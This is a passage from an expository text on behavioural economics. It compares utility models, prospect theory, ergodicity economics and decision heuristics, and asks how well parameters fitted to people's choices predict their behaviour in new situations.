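Here xᵢ is the wealth the person would have after outcome i, pᵢ is the probability of that outcome, and the sum covers all outcomes. The parameter η (eta) is her relative risk aversion. When η is 0, utility equals wealth, so she cares only about her expected wealth. The higher η is, the more a loss outweighs a gain of the same size. When η is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm of wealth instead.

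Suppose she has €1,000 and can toss a coin to win €500 or lose €400. She would end up with €1,500 or €600, an average of €1,050, so she accepts if her η is 0. If her η is 1, taking the toss is worth the same to her as having €949 for certain, so she refuses. She switches from accepting to refusing at an η of about 0.5, so her choice shows only whether her η is above or below that value. An observer needs many different gambles to estimate it more precisely.

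Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, replaces wealth with gains and losses and also distorts the probabilities:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ · (−x)^β for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ) for gains, with δ in place of γ for losses

The value v depends on x, the change from a reference point such as the person's present wealth. The exponents α and β set how quickly the effect of further gains and losses diminishes, and λ sets how much more losses count than gains. The weight w replaces the probability p, and γ and δ control how far the two differ. For a gamble with two gains, the better one gets the weight w(p) and the worse one gets 1 − w(p). With more outcomes, one ranks them and calculates each weight from the probability of doing at least that well, which is why the theory is called cumulative.

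Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With these numbers, a 5% chance of winning gets a weight of about 13%, so a 5% chance of €100 is worth about €10. A 95% chance gets a weight of only 79%, so a 95% chance of €100 is worth about €77. A person with the same parameters is thus risk-seeking in the first case and risk-averse in the second, as in the fourfold pattern.

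Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function in 1999 for choices that affect other people. For two people, it is:

U = x − envy · max(y − x, 0) − guilt · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the person's own payoff and y is the other person's. The envy parameter is how much utility she loses for each euro she is behind, and the guilt parameter is how much she loses for each euro she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

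Suppose a cashier can split €10 in tips equally with a colleague or keep €8 and leave €2. If her guilt parameter is 0.6, the unequal split is worth 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 to her, so she prefers the equal one, which is worth 5. If it is 0.3, the unequal split is worth 6.2 and she takes it. For a colleague with an envy parameter of 0.5, the unequal split is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so the colleague would rather they both got nothing.

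### Predicting a situation nobody has observed

Suppose an economist estimates one person's η as 0.3 from her car insurance, 0.6 from her home insurance and 0.9 from her investments. He wants to know whether she will accept the coin toss, which she will do if her η is below about 0.5.

If he gives each situation its own free parameter, his model fits all three estimates perfectly, but it can't predict anything about the coin toss. He can only let her toss the coin or refuse, and then add a fourth parameter.

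He could instead assume that her parameters all come from a common distribution. The three estimates have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so if the distribution is normal, about 95% of her parameters should lie between 0 and 1.2. He would then estimate about a 63% chance that she refuses the toss, or closer to 50% if he allowed for having only three estimates. This prediction depends on the toss being the same sort of situation as the other three.

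A more ambitious economist might make η a stated function of some feature of the situation. If she had €1,000 at stake with her car, €10,000 with her house and €100,000 in investments, he could propose that η is 0.3 at €1,000 and rises by 0.3 with every tenfold increase in the amount at stake. For a possible loss of €400, the rule gives an η of about 0.18, so he would predict that she accepts. He could easily be wrong, since many other rules fit the same three estimates. Perhaps she is more careful with her house because her children live in it. But he has made his prediction in advance, so a refusal would count against his rule.

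Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, give an example of such a rule, though their model has no utility function. Instead, people remember how often each option was acceptable in each context. When they meet a new set of options, they more readily recall contexts that share more options with it, and they average what they remember. Suppose a diner found fish acceptable 80% of the time in the canteen and 20% in restaurants, and fish was equally common in both. If a new menu makes her three times as likely to recall the canteen, the model gives fish a 65% chance of being acceptable. If the new menu shares no dishes with any she has seen, the model cannot use overlap to weight her memories.

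### Insurance and learned probabilities

Levon Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum tested in 2011 whether a single degree of risk aversion could explain each household's insurance choices. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that it could not, because the risk aversion inferred for American households differed between car and home insurance, and even between car insurance for collisions and car insurance for other damage.

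The test assumed that households maximise expected utility and judge their chances of a claim correctly. Suppose a household pays an extra €60 a year to reduce its share of any claim by €250. If the chance of a claim is 10%, the extra cover saves €25 a year on average, so buying it looks like risk aversion. But a household that believes the chance is 30% expects to save €75 and would buy the cover even if it did not mind risk. The result is good evidence against a fixed degree of risk aversion combined with accurate beliefs, but it doesn't show which of the two assumptions is wrong.

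How people learn about a risk can also change their apparent attitude to it. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023), in *Explaining the description‑experience gap in risky decision‑making*, use the example of a choice between an 80% chance of $4 and $3 for certain. People who read the probabilities tend to take the $3, while people who learn them by drawing sample outcomes from each option tend to take the gamble. In terms of prospect theory, those who read the probabilities give too much weight to the rare outcome of getting nothing, so their γ would be below 1. Those who draw samples give it too little weight, so their γ would be above 1.

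Small samples explain some of this. Someone who draws five times from the gamble has about a one in three chance of seeing it pay every time, and could reasonably think it safer than it is. But when Christoph Ungemach and colleagues made the outcomes people saw match the true probabilities, people still gave rare events too little weight. A later meta-analysis covering more than 6,000 people had similar results.

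The direction of the effect is less certain than Hertwig and Gigerenzer suggest when they say that the fourfold pattern reverses. Andreas Glöckner and colleagues fitted prospect theory to data from several earlier studies and found that rare events carried *more* weight after experience than after description. They found the usual gap when one of the options was certain and the reverse when both were risky. David Kellen and colleagues also found the reverse among more than 100 people who faced the same 114 gambles in both forms. So an observer who knew only that a person would learn from experience could not be confident which way to adjust her γ.

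Haines and colleagues think that these estimates rest on a mistaken assumption about memory. Researchers usually set each probability to the proportion of draws in which the person saw the outcome, as if she remembered all of them equally well. A simple learning rule gives different results:

new estimate = old estimate + A · (I − old estimate)

Here I is 1 if the outcome occurred on the latest draw and 0 otherwise, and A is the learning rate. Suppose a person first estimates a 50% chance of winning $4 and has a learning rate of 0.3. If she draws $4 three times and then nothing, her estimate ends at 58%. If she draws nothing first and then $4 three times, it ends at 78%. An analyst using the usual method would use 75% for both orders and attribute the difference in her choices to probability weighting.

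Haines and colleagues fitted models to choices by 104 people across the 114 gambles, and found that models of learning and memory explained behaviour that changes in values and probability weights could not. If they are right, much of what changes between description and experience is the person's information about the gambles, and an observer would be wrong to read the shift in γ as a change in what the person cares about.

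### One aim, two utility functions

A fitted parameter can also vary because the same aim requires different choices in different environments. In the coin toss, a person with €1,000 stood to win €500 or lose €400. If she repeats the toss with the same sums, she gains an average of €50 each time. If she instead wins half of her current money or loses 40% of it, one win and one loss take her from €1,000 to €1,500 and then to €900. After 100 tosses with 50 wins, she would have about €5 left. The average over all possible sequences would be more than €130,000, but only because a few extremely lucky sequences end in very large sums.

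Someone who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over time should therefore accept the toss when the sums are fixed and refuse it when they are percentages. Her growth rate is the average change per toss in her wealth when the sums are fixed, and in the *logarithm* of her wealth when they are percentages. An observer who fitted the power function to her choices would find an η of 0 for fixed sums and 1 for percentages. The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators have built a general theory of decisions, called ergodicity economics, on this idea.

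Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this prediction on 18 people in Copenhagen. On each of two days, participants received 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and watched a series of images change the amount. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the other, each image multiplied their money by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two. The instructions were the same on both days and did not mention the difference. Participants then made 312 choices between pairs of images, knowing that a fair coin toss would decide which image in the chosen pair counted. They did not see the results, and at the end of the day a computer applied ten randomly chosen ones to their money.

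The most likely value of η was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. Every participant's estimate rose, and the average rise was 1.00 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.17); the theory predicted 1. A model with an average η of 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day explained the choices better than a power function with a constant η or prospect theory with constant parameters.

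A model with a free η for each day could also have fitted the data, but it would have fitted a fall in η just as well. The growth theory predicted the direction and size of the change because it made η depend on one feature, whether gains add or multiply. Meder and colleagues interpret the shift as a sign of a stable preference for growing wealth. Similarly, a driver who always wants to arrive as soon as she safely can will drive at 50 km/h in town and 120 on the motorway. An observer who thought she cared about speed itself would wrongly conclude that her values had changed when she left town.

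The raw choices support this interpretation less evenly than the fitted parameters do. On each day, a person with an η of 0 and a person with an η of 1 would have disagreed about only 25 of the 312 choices. On the multiplicative day, participants chose as the person with an η of 1 would in 72% of these. On the additive day, they should mostly have chosen as the person with an η of 0 would, but they were split almost evenly. The estimate of 0.15 therefore depends on how the model uses the other choices.

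### Criticism and replication

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, objected that Meder and colleagues, in an earlier version of the study, had analysed each choice as if it were the only one, although participants received only the final amount. Apart from any effect of the limits on payment, this matters little for the two utility functions that the growth theory predicts, because a person can maximise the average final sum in the additive game, or its average logarithm in the multiplicative game, by taking each choice separately. Analysing choices this way could still distort estimates of η for people with other utility functions.

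Doctor and colleagues offer another explanation for the shift. People are bad at judging exponential growth, so participants would have been less sure where their choices would lead on the multiplicative day, and people generally avoid options whose probabilities they don't know. This would explain why participants became more cautious, but not why η should rise by about one.

The study also left out probability weighting because every gamble was a fair coin toss, but Doctor and colleagues show that weighting still matters there. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount and must choose between a coin toss for 90 or 10 and a coin toss for 60 or 40. If she gives the better outcome a weight of 0.4, the tosses are worth 42 and 48 to her, and she looks risk-averse. If she gives it a weight of 0.6, they are worth 58 and 52, and she looks risk-seeking. For this to explain the whole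 result, however, the weight would have to fall when gains multiply, which would replace one situation-specific parameter with another.

In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 58 people and registered their analysis in advance. To reduce uncertainty, they kept each person's wealth on the screen and applied the result of every choice immediately. All 58 estimates of η were higher when gains multiplied, and they were closer to the growth theory's predictions than to a constant η. The statistical method pulled each estimate towards the group's average for that condition, so the unanimous result is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment also used only coin tosses, so the objection about probability weighting still applies. The replication was not independent, because Peters and one of the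 researchers from the first experiment took part.

People with a higher η than others in one condition still tended to have a higher η in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. The best prediction of a person's η in a new environment would start from the value suited to that environment, then adjust for how far the person's η had been above or below the suitable value in earlier environments.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2022) ran a separate experiment, reported in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*. According to Skjold and colleagues, participants became more risk-averse when gains multiplied, but only if they had to decide under time pressure. A complete rule for η may therefore also have to include the time available.

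Even if participants did maximise growth in the game, people are unlikely to aim for growth everywhere. Doctor and colleagues imagine a choice between two processes that each run for three rounds. In every round, the first is certain to reduce a person's wealth to a thousandth of its value. The second has a 99.99% chance of multiplying it by ten in each round, but otherwise wipes out practically everything. That rare loss is so extreme that the first process has the higher average growth rate, yet almost anyone would choose the second. In ordinary life, people also want to spend money along the way, for example while raising children.

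Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, argues that the theory has produced few predictions that could prove it wrong. For instance, it does not specify how much someone should save and spend when young, in middle age and in retirement. The label "pseudoscience" is hard to reconcile with the experiments, because the predicted rise of one in η could easily have failed to appear. But the complaint about the theory's narrow scope is fair.

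Toda's own example also shows why it took two environments to test the theory. For an investor who divides her wealth between shares and a safe asset, expected utility theory with the power function recommends putting this fraction in shares:

fraction = (expected return on shares − safe return) / (η · variance of the return on shares)

Suppose that shares return 6% on average with a variance of 0.04 and that the safe asset returns 2%. An investor with an η of 2 puts half her wealth in shares. An investor with an η of 1 puts all of it in shares, and so does one who maximises growth. Someone who saw only the all-share portfolio could not tell whether the investor had an η of 1 in every situation or was maximising growth and would have an η of 0 where gains add rather than compound.

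### Separating social motives

Social motives can coincide in the same way. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tried to separate them with games in which one person chooses between two pairs of payoffs, one for herself and one for another player. They drew every payoff at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games. A basic version of their utility function extends Fehr and Schmidt's:

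U = self · x^k + other · y^k − envy · max(y − x, 0)^k − guilt · max(x − y, 0)^k

The weights "self" and "other" measure how much the chooser values each person's payoff, regardless of the gap between the payoffs. The exponent k sets whether large payoffs and gaps count for more or less than in proportion to their size. The temperature parameter is the inverse of the precision in the softmax rule. Stanley and colleagues later add two parameters for loss aversion, and the function they finally selected from 526 candidates has seven parameters.

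Suppose a cashier chooses 3 each for herself and her colleague over 4 for herself and 1 for her colleague. With "self" and k both equal to 1, her choice fits either a weight of 0.6 on her colleague's payoff and no guilt, or no weight on that payoff and a guilt parameter of 0.4. If she can then choose between 3 each and 2 for herself and 5 for her colleague, she will give up a unit only if she puts weight on her colleague's payoff. An observer who had seen only the first choice could not have predicted the second.

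Stanley and colleagues also model an observer who starts with a probability distribution over the parameters and updates it after every choice. This Utility Bayesian Model matched people's predictions of other players better than non-Bayesian alternatives did, and better than over 15,000 models that sorted players into fixed types. For a new player, it gives a range of likely choices that narrows as evidence accumulates.

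Most people in these games valued a stranger's payoff, but gave their own about nine times as much weight. They minded being ahead more than being behind, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. People who predicted others' choices initially expected them to mind being behind more, so ordinary observers may misjudge others' values when they first meet them.

The model assigns each person one set of parameters across these games, and most of the variation it describes is between people. By design, it leaves out reputation and reciprocity. A cashier's parameters would help predict how she divides money with a stranger, but not how her behaviour changes when the owner is watching.

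### Prediction without a description of the process

Hertwig and Gigerenzer would still be sceptical of a function with seven parameters. They describe the additions to expected utility theory, such as random errors, preferences that vary at random, and the parameters of prospect theory, as "repairs", a term they take from the economist Reinhard Selten. On this view, the insurance results would require another parameter for each kind of policy. They also object that people could hardly do such complex calculations, so the models only describe people as choosing *as if* they had done them, and each repair makes the real process harder to see.

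Milton Friedman gave the standard reply in 1953. A good billiards player does not solve equations before a shot, but one can predict his shots well by assuming that he does. Stanley and colleagues take a similar position on the Utility Bayesian Model. It specifies the problem an observer has to solve, but they do not claim that the brain performs the model's calculations.

The reply works best when the new situation is much like the old ones. The player's shots would still be predictable on another table of the same kind, but perhaps not with a heavier ball, because then it matters whether he adjusts by feel or by habit. Prospect theory fitted to described gambles may predict choices in other described gambles very well. But its parameters give no reason to expect that people will choose differently after drawing samples, whereas a researcher who knew how people forget could have expected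 the order of the draws to matter.

A model can predict behaviour in a new situation without describing how people decide, if it specifies which feature of the situation matters and how. The growth theory made such predictions in the Copenhagen experiments, although nobody supposes that the participants were calculating logarithms. A model with a free parameter for every situation is fully open to the charge of being repaired after the fact, because no choice could count against it.

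## Telling the two accounts apart by predicting new situations

A person who buys a lottery ticket every week may be following a simple decision rule or maximising a utility function, and both models will usually fit her record of purchases. Comparing how well they fit seldom shows which is right when all the choices come from one kind of situation, because an observer can often adjust one model until it matches an agent who is really using the other. To tell them apart, the observer has to predict choices in a held-out situation, one whose data he did not use for fitting and in which the models predict different choices.

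### How a perfect fit can mislead

Suppose an agent uses the priority heuristic, which compares the minimum gains first, then their probabilities and finally the maximum gains. An observer who doesn't know this offers her a choice between a 5% chance of winning 100 and various sure gains. She prefers the gamble to a sure 9 but not to a sure 10, because she decides on the minimum gains alone when they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain, which here is 10.

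The observer describes her with a utility function in which a gain of x has a utility of x^a. If a is 1, she is neutral towards risk, and if it is higher, she is risk-seeking. Her two choices put limits on a:

0.05 · 100^a > 9^a, so a > ln 20 / ln(100/9) ≈ 1.244

0.05 · 100^a < 10^a, so a < ln 20 / ln 10 ≈ 1.301

Any value between these limits fits both choices. If he offered her every other whole sum against the same gamble, the function would still fit perfectly.

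He now uses the function to predict whether she will take a 20% chance of 100 or a sure 25. It gives the gamble the higher value if 0.20 · 100^a > 25^a, which is true for any a above ln 5 / ln 4, or about 1.161. He therefore predicts that she will gamble. But she compares the minimum gains, 0 and 25, and takes the 25. She also prefers a sure 95 to a 95% chance of 100. The function fits that choice only if 0.95^a is greater than 0.95, which means a must be below 1. No single a fits both this choice and her choices at 5%.

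The same mistake is possible in the other direction. An agent who really has a utility function with an a of 1.27 values the 5% chance of 100 at about 9.45, so she also takes it over a sure 9 but prefers a sure 10. Both choices fit the priority heuristic exactly, so an observer who believed in it would wrongly expect her to take a sure 95 over a 95% chance of 100.

A utility theorist could reply that the power function was too simple. Cumulative prospect theory, which also distorts the probabilities, predicts the choices of the agent who uses the heuristic much better. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters from 1992, a 5% chance of 100 is worth 9.98, a 20% chance is worth 21.7 and a 95% chance is worth 76.9. These values match all four of her choices, although nobody fitted the parameters to them.

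| Choice | Priority heuristic | Utility x^1.27 | Prospect theory, 1992 medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of 100, or 9 for sure | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| 5% chance of 100, or 10 for sure | Sure gain | Sure gain | Sure gain |
| 20% chance of 100, or 25 for sure | Sure gain | Gamble | Sure gain |
| 95% chance of 100, or 95 for sure | Sure gain | Gamble | Sure gain |
| 20% chance of 100, or 15 for sure | Sure gain | Gamble | Gamble |

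To test prospect theory against the heuristic, an observer would need a choice like the fifth, where the sure gain is large enough to end the heuristic's search but worth less than the gamble under prospect theory. He could not tell the two apart from the first four choices, however many people he asked.

### Heuristics described by prospect theory

The agent in the table is not a special case. In *How the twain can meet*, Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017) simulated five heuristics on sets of 180 pairs of gambles and fitted prospect theory to the simulated choices. The five were the priority heuristic, minimax (which picks the gamble with the better worst outcome), maximax (the better best outcome), the least-likely heuristic (the less probable worst outcome) and the most-likely heuristic (the better most probable outcome).

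Prospect theory reproduced between 57% and 95% of the choices, and in most cases more than 70%. It fit maximax especially well, since it can give almost all the weight to the best outcome. It fit the most-likely heuristic less well, because the outcome that decides the choice may be the best one in one pair of gambles and the worst one in the next.

The fitted parameters also reflected how each heuristic worked. Fitted sensitivity to probability was low for minimax and maximax, which ignore probabilities, and close to 1 for the least-likely and most-likely heuristics, which always use them. The priority heuristic fell in between, and its fitted sensitivity rose when Pachur and colleagues changed the gambles so that probabilities decided 75% of its choices instead of 25%. An economist who saw only the estimates would wrongly conclude that the agent's preferences depended on the situation.

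The most-likely heuristic was an even clearer example. In laboratory gambles, where the size of a payoff is usually unrelated to its probability, the fitted parameters made the heuristic look risk-neutral. Outside the laboratory, large gains and losses tend to be rare. When the simulated gambles shared this feature, the parameter for how attractive the chance of a gain seems fell from 1.72 to 0.27, and the heuristic looked risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses. The laboratory estimate would therefore have been a poor guide to the same agent's choices in more realistic gambles.

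Despite this overlap, an observer who sees enough varied choices can usually identify the right model. Pachur and colleagues simulated the choices that the five heuristics and prospect theory predict for 180 pairs of gambles, reversed some at random to represent errors, and used a statistical method to identify which model had produced the choices. The method was always right when up to a third of the choices were errors. With 40% errors, it still identified each heuristic more than 90% of the time, but it identified prospect theory only 28% of the time and usually classified its choices as guesses.

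Identifying a heuristic from its typical prospect-theory parameters was harder. Even with errors in fewer than 7% of choices, the method misclassified maximax as the most-likely heuristic in 89% of the simulations. Fitted parameters may suggest which heuristic a person uses, but they are weak evidence unless that person makes very few errors.

### Predicting the same people's later choices

*Cognitive models of risky choice* (Glöckner and Pachur, 2012) reports the most direct test of the two accounts in people. Glöckner and Pachur fitted prospect theory to each person's choices and tested whether the resulting parameters predicted that person's choices a week later. According to *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models* (Scheibehenne and Pachur, 2014), 64 people chose between 138 pairs of gambles in each session, with outcomes from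 a loss of €1,000 to a gain of €1,200. Only 38 of the pairs appeared in both sessions, so most of the choices in the second session were new. One choice per session counted for real money at a reduced rate.

In a study by Pachur and colleagues, prospect theory with parameters fitted to each person predicted people's choices better than expected value, prospect theory with the same parameters for everyone, or any of 13 heuristics, including the priority heuristic. Something about each person carried over from one week to the next, and the utility model measured it well enough to improve the predictions. But the second session was very similar to the first, with the same kind of gamble and payment, so the result is little evidence of how well the parameters would predict a person's choice of insurance.

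All the parameters were correlated between the two weeks, more strongly in a simpler version of the theory. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2013), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, call the correlations moderate. In a separate experiment in *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* (2012), 86 people took the same kind of test twice, a month apart. The average parameters hardly changed, but the individual parameters of a third of the participants changed significantly.

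Some of this apparent change may arise because different combinations of parameters can produce similar valuations. A person who weighted probabilities correctly and had a utility function of x^1.30 would value a 5% chance of 100 at about 10, as would someone with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters. Estimates can therefore move from one combination to another between sessions even though the person's preferences have hardly changed. An observer should therefore trust a prediction made from all of the person's parameters together more than any single parameter.

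Researchers can try to steady the estimates by pulling each person's parameters towards the group's average. When Scheibehenne and Pachur did this with the same data, the estimates changed less between sessions, but people's rankings did not become more stable. For one of prospect theory's rivals, they found that some people with extreme values in the first week had equally extreme values in the second, so the method had treated lasting differences between people as errors.

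Peterson, Mancoridis and Griffiths later compared many more theories in *To each their own theory* (2023). They fitted 23 models to the choices of 300 people, each of whom had faced 60 pairs of gambles five times, and scored each model only on choices left out of the fitting. Most models predicted at least one person's choices best, but the heuristics did worst overall.

The best model overall was a version of prospect theory that uses one of two utility functions and one of two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the gambles on offer. It is a utility model whose parameters vary with the situation, and it succeeded because it has a general rule for when they change. Peterson and colleagues could learn that rule from 10,000 other choice problems before fitting the model to individuals. An observer who had only seen one person make a few dozen choices could not have worked out the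 rule from them.

The scoring may have put the heuristics at a slight disadvantage. Peterson and colleagues describe them as naming one gamble, whereas the utility models give a probability of choosing each. Suppose two models both predict the choice correctly 70% of the time. If one always gives its predicted gamble a probability of 100%, its average squared error is 0.30. If the other always gives its predicted gamble a probability of 70%, its error is 0.21. Adding a choice rule to the heuristics, as Spiliopoulos and Hertwig recommend, would remove this disadvantage if it did affect the scores.

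### Complicated choices and unpleasant outcomes

Simple gambles for money may suit utility models best. To see whether people decide differently about their health, Pachur and colleagues asked 80 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine, such as fatigue, hallucinations and memory loss. The students then made 44 choices between medicines that might cause these side effects, and 44 choices between gambles in which they might lose the sums they had named. The probabilities were the same in both sets, and all the choices were hypothetical.

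For money, expected value best fitted the choices of 91% of the students, and minimax best fitted those of 5%. For medicines, the figures were 51% and 36%. A student who used minimax might accept a high chance of fatigue to avoid a tiny chance of memory loss. The same students made both sets of choices, so many appear to have changed how they decided when the outcomes became more unpleasant.

Prospect theory could describe the change with different parameters for medicines, mainly lower sensitivity to probability and more aversion to risk. But it fitted the choices between medicines much less closely than the choices about money. An observer who had only watched these students gamble would have expected them to consider the probability of a side effect, and would probably have been wrong about roughly a third of them.

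The sums that students named may have been a poor measure of how much they minded each side effect. If the sums put the side effects in the right order but got the gaps between them wrong, expected value would predict the students' choices badly, while minimax, which depends only on the order, would be largely unaffected. Some students could then have seemed to use minimax even though they were weighing probabilities as carefully as before.

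How much detail people have to take in may also matter. In *Heuristics Unveiled*, Georgalos and Nabil (2023) reanalysed several earlier experiments that involved gains, losses, time pressure or complicated gambles. For each person, they compared four versions of prospect theory with toolboxes of two to five heuristics from a list of 11. The share of people whose choices fitted a toolbox better ranged from 2% to 67% and was higher where the choices were more complex. People also seemed to use fewer heuristics in the more complex tasks.

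Because the data came from separate experiments, this mostly compares different groups and doesn't directly show one person switching to heuristics as choices become more complicated. Time pressure alone may have a smaller effect. Georgalos and Nabil discuss an experiment by Sebastian Olschewski and Jörg Rieskamp in which the increase in heuristics under time pressure was slight and not statistically significant. Olschewski and Rieskamp attributed it to less consistent choices.

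The most popular heuristics in the reanalysis were cautious ones, such as minimax and the least-likely heuristic, and maximax was among the least popular. This is awkward for Hertwig and Gigerenzer, who did not want to use a person's caution to explain which rule they choose, because that would reintroduce risk preferences.

### How much to penalise flexibility

The more freely a model can bend to fit the data, the better it will fit, even if it is wrong. Researchers therefore penalise flexible models, and the size of the penalty can decide which account wins. A common method is the Bayesian information criterion, where the model with the lower score wins:

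BIC = −2 · ln L + k · ln N

Here L is the probability that the model gives to the observed choices at its best-fitting parameter values, k is the number of parameters and N is the number of choices.

Suppose a heuristic with one parameter, its error rate, matches 135 of a person's 180 choices. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a version of prospect theory with six parameters has an additional penalty of 5 × ln 180, or about 26. If it also has a constant error rate, it must match at least 146 choices to be preferred. If it matches 140, it fits better than the heuristic, but a researcher who used the criterion would still prefer the heuristic because it is less flexible.

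Counting parameters gives only a rough measure of flexibility, because two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how many patterns of choice they can fit. When Pachur and colleagues applied this criterion to their simulated choices, it gave similar results to their main method at low error rates. At error rates of 43% or more, however, it picked prospect theory far too often when something else had produced the choices. Their main method, which also accounted for the form of each model's equations, classified most of these very noisy choices as guesses.

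Counting parameters also doesn't account for a theorist's freedom to choose among heuristics. Georgalos and Nabil's 11 heuristics can form 1,012 different toolboxes of two to five rules. If a researcher fits them all to one person's data and keeps the best, some will fit well by luck. A comparison with only four versions of prospect theory then favours the toolbox unless the researcher also corrects for the number of toolboxes tried.

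Dale Stahl found in 2018 that toolboxes tended to overfit the choices he had used to estimate them. When data are limited, he advised using expected utility theory to forecast people's future choices, even if one believes that they really use a toolbox. A simple model that is slightly wrong can make smaller errors than the true model if there is too little data to estimate the true one. Georgalos and Nabil attribute part of Stahl's result to his estimation method and report that Bayesian methods greatly reduce this overfitting.

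Testing models on choices they were not fitted to avoids the argument about the right penalty for complexity. A model fitted to noise in the old choices will predict the new ones badly, while a complex model that captures a real pattern will predict them well. Georgalos and Nabil report that Florian Mohnert and colleagues tested a toolbox of strategies this way in 2019 and found that it predicted people's choices better than any single strategy but worse than prospect theory.

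For ordinary money gambles, then, an observer with a long record of someone's choices should use a utility model with parameters fitted to that person, or a simpler one if the record is short. Heuristics deserve more trust when the options are complicated or the outcomes are frightening, but the evidence for this is mainly how well they fit choices people had already made. Nobody seems to have shown yet that a toolbox of heuristics fitted to a person's simple choices can predict their complicated ones.

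### The same person in different tasks

Yechiam and Busemeyer (2008), in *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models*, tested whether a person's parameters carry over to a different task. In each of two studies, 90 students played three games. In each game, they pressed one of two buttons 200 times and learned from the outcomes which was better. In one game of the first study, one button always gave 10 points, and the other usually gave 20 but sometimes took away about 90. In another, one button gave 25 points on average with little variation, and the other gave 100 on average but varied so much that players often lost points. The second study swapped the gains and losses.

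Yechiam and Busemeyer compared two models that both describe a player by how heavily she weighs gains relative to losses, how fast she learns and how consistently she chooses. In the delta model, a player updates her estimate of a button's value only when she presses it. In the decay model, her estimates for both buttons also fade a little on every turn. The decay model fitted the first study's choices better.

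However, the delta model was better at predicting a player's choices in a new game. With parameters from the highly variable game, it predicted the other two games better than a coin toss for 74% of players on average, compared with 59% for the decay model. With parameters from either of the other games, both models did worse than a coin toss for most players. The model that best describes what someone does in one task can therefore be a poor choice for predicting what she does in the next.

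Few of the parameters themselves carried over between games. In the first study, the delta model's weight on gains correlated at 0.24 between two of the games and close to zero between the other pairs. The tendency to press the riskier button correlated at 0.37 between the same two games, or 0.21 over the first 100 turns, which were used to estimate the parameters.

To see whether the parameters added anything to this simple measure, Yechiam and Busemeyer used players' results in the highly variable game to predict how often they took risks in another game. In the first study, the parameters explained 9.2% of the differences between players, and the earlier rate of risk-taking explained 4.5%. In the second study, the two did about equally well, at 12.0% and 12.7%. Both left most of the differences unexplained in each study.

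A model that predicts well has not necessarily measured something stable. In the second study, one adjustment to the delta model raised the share of players it predicted successfully in new games from 61% to 81%, but none of the adjusted model's parameters correlated significantly between games. Yechiam and Busemeyer suggest that a parameter may have had different functions in different games, or that a wide range of parameter values may have produced similar predictions.

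The carry-over is also incomplete when people read about the probabilities in one task and learn them from experience in another. In *Description-based and experience-based decisions*, Kudryavtsev and Pavlodsky (2012) tested 75 students and found that only some model parameters were consistent across the two tasks. Prospect theory best fitted the described gambles, and a learning model the experienced ones. But models in which gains and losses counted in proportion to their size carried over better than models with more flexible curves.

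Andreas Pedroni and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion in 2017, after measuring the risk preferences of 1,507 people with six methods. Neither people's rankings nor their prospect-theory parameters were consistent across methods. This was partly because people did not use the same strategy throughout, as one would expect if they have an adaptive toolbox.

Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis in 2025, covering 358 measures of risk preference and more than 579,000 people. People's reports of how willing they were to take risks, or how often they took them, were more stable over time than measures of their choices in tasks. But different measures agreed poorly with one another, so even a stable answer to one question about risk may be little help in predicting how the same person would respond to another.

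### Social preferences across games

Economists have run similar tests with people's concern for others. In an experiment reported in 2011, Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann had the same people play several games. They used two of the games to estimate each person's envy and guilt parameters in Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, then checked whether these predicted the person's choices in the other games.

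Suppose someone prefers €12 each to an outcome in which she gets €20 and the other person gets nothing. The unequal outcome is worth 20 − 20 × guilt to her, so her guilt parameter must be above 0.4. In a second game, her partner has already cooperated. She can cooperate too, so that both get €14, or take €17 and leave him €7. Taking €17 is worth 17 − 10 × guilt to her, which is less than 14 whenever guilt is above 0.3, so she should cooperate.

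Blanco and colleagues found that such predictions worked fairly well for the group as a whole but much less well for individuals. In an invented example, 60% of people have a guilt parameter above 0.3, and the theory predicts that these people will cooperate in the second game. If 60% of people do cooperate, the theory predicts the overall rate perfectly. But if cooperation is unrelated to whether someone's parameter is above 0.3, the prediction is right for only 52% of individuals, hardly better than a coin toss. A shop owner who had measured his cashiers in this way could forecast how much money they would return to customers in total, but he couldn't safely use the results to choose which of them to leave in charge of the till.

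Blanco and colleagues concluded that the parameters had captured different motives in different games. A person may split money with a stranger because she dislikes inequality, but cooperate with a partner who has already cooperated because she wants to repay him. Both motives count as guilt in Fehr and Schmidt's function, so parameters fitted to one game predict choices in the other poorly if people differ in how much each motive matters to them.

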